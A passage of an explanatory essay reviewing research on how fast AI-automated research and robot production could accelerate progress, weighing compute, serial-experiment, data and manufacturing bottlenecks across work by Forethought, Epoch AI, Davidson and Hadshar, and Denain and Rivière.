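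Davidson also thinks that low ceilings are implausible in themselves. He finds it hard to believe that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could not make software progress ten times faster, given that they could design better experiments and stop bad ones early. This is the weakest of his arguments, because someone who expects a strong bottleneck will not share the intuition, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

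His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, so the bottleneck would matter little at first and perhaps a great deal later. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, with no new hardware, AI software will improve enough within a year to match a 100,000-fold increase in the computing power used for training.

Forethought has since described another way a shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration. Some improvements work best when companies also train larger models, so software might improve only half as fast if the computing power used for training stopped growing. That would cut the central estimate from 1.2 doublings per doubling of effort to 0.6, which is too low for progress to accelerate.

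### Work that has to happen in order

More computing lets a company run more experiments at once, but it doesn't shorten an experiment in which each step depends on the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists this limit as one of two main obstacles to such an explosion, along with the fixed supply of chips. If each generation of AI takes three months to train and helps to design the next, there can be only four generations a year. To fit ten years of progress into one, each generation would have to deliver two and a half years of progress. Forethought thinks there are plausible ways around both obstacles. Companies can improve a finished model much faster than they can train a new one, and more efficient methods might shorten training.

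Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that most models of takeoff miss this limit. In these models, technology can advance at any speed if enough researchers work on it. He imagines engineers at a robot factory trying to make the robots more cheaply. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

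Researchers also need ways to divide the work and combine the results. A million AI researchers who all have the same idea would accomplish little more than one. Trammell expects AI systems to coordinate more easily than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know, but he thinks that any set of tools still limits how many researchers can be useful at once. An accurate simulator of the factory would raise that limit by letting engineers test many changes to the factory at the same time, so simulation can speed up research even when it doesn't reduce the number of tests.

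Trammell describes three possible outcomes. If the tools for working in parallel improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

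He concludes that automating research will probably still cause a technological explosion, but that nobody can yet forecast its timing from past growth rates. Hardly anyone has measured the key quantity, which is how many AI agents can work on a problem before adding more stops helping. He suggests measuring it by giving larger and larger teams of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. This would be fairly cheap in software but much harder in materials science, where each agent would need a furnace.

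### Whether AI will run short of data

Experiments also supply the data that AI systems learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow a takeoff but not stop it.

Today's AI systems need far more examples to learn from than people do, and they learned AI research from millions of posts and programs written by people. When AI invents a new method, no such collection will exist for it, so the systems could be worse at using their own inventions than at using methods people developed. They will also have to produce training data better than anything people have written, which is harder than collecting existing work.

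Forethought expects these difficulties to slow every step by roughly the same proportion. If three steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, making each 50% longer gives 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 months to 31.5, but each step still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if a lack of data more than doubled the length of a software takeoff. It is less confident about the period before the takeoff, when a lack of examples could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

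The argument about other work depends on AI discovering a way to learn from as few examples as a person needs. Companies would then collect the examples quickly. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, an AI system would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the software takeoff.

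This answer is reasonable for jobs that people already know how to do, but recordings of 1,000 materials scientists would not show whether an untried alloy cracks after ten years.

### Robots, factories and the physical economy

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect the physical economy to speed up later and more slowly than AI research. Once a company has trained a new AI system, it can immediately run millions of copies, but it would need years to build millions of robots. They say some kinds of technology may not accelerate until this industrial growth has begun, because until then researchers will lack the equipment for experiments.

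Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over and build more robots, perhaps doubling their number in about a year at first. Eventually, very small machines might double in days or weeks. They base that figure on fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can multiply that fast, but they aren't evidence that a factory can.

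They estimate from the history of other industries that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the doubling time falls below a week after about six years. This takes about two years if the growth rate doubles after every doubling, and about ten if it doubles after every five.

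The timetable assumes that tests keep up with production. If a durability test of a new joint takes six months and the number of robots doubles every month, there will be 64 times as many robots before anyone knows whether the joint lasts. Manufacturers could accept the risk that it fails or keep using older designs, but either choice would slow production somewhat.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The industrial explosion* objects that these estimates are too slow because they underrate superintelligence. The commenter imagines engineered living robots that build giant factories and mines, and questions why evolution should have set the limit on speed. Evolution probably hasn't set that limit, but somebody would first have to learn how to engineer such organisms, which would take experiments in biology.

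In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) studied robot production as it is now. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand suddenly soared, the supply of precision gears for the joints would limit output to about 500,000 a year until suppliers expanded. Building a new factory takes at best six to nine months in China, and usually two years or more in the West. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

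In Denain and Rivière's closest historical comparisons, such as tank production in the Second World War, sudden demand made yearly growth 1.4 to 2.2 times faster. For established types of robot, that would mean output doubling every 10 to 16 months, close to Davidson and Hadshar's initial estimate of about a year. The agreement is encouraging but limited, because Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and leave out robots that build robots.

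### How hard is each technology?

Forecasts of what follows a software takeoff often name particular inventions. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that, a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents gets to work, they will probably have nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it does all AI research, but objects that almost nobody has worked out how hard these inventions are.

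The paper proposes that some researchers choose one technology, define it exactly, state their assumptions about the AI and its equipment, and estimate how long development would take. The only public example it gives is Damon Binder's design for a solar power system. Binder found that such a system could double in size in a matter of weeks if robot labour were plentiful.

This kind of study can show that a technology is possible, but not how many tests it will take, as Epoch AI's own examples illustrate. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space. A rocket first got there 41 years later, and engineers spent much of that time building and testing engines.

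A useful study would therefore list the experiments a technology needs, how long each takes, and which must wait for others. Epoch AI draws no general conclusion about speed, because the answer will differ between technologies.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three ways the loops might combine. In the gradual scenario, software and chip design can't keep progress accelerating by themselves. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as factories and robots multiply. In the bumpy scenario, software improves very fast until it is about 1,000 times more efficient, which they compare to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Software improvement then slows, and further progress depends on new chips and factories. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips and building factories.

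The rapid scenario requires AI to develop better ways of making chips and building factories before it has many more factories and laboratories to test them in, so it would have to rely on existing equipment, old data and simulation. In the bumpy scenario, companies would have much better AI within months but would still have to wait for the next generation of chip factories, which now take years to build. Davidson and colleagues think people have given little thought to how to use such a delay.
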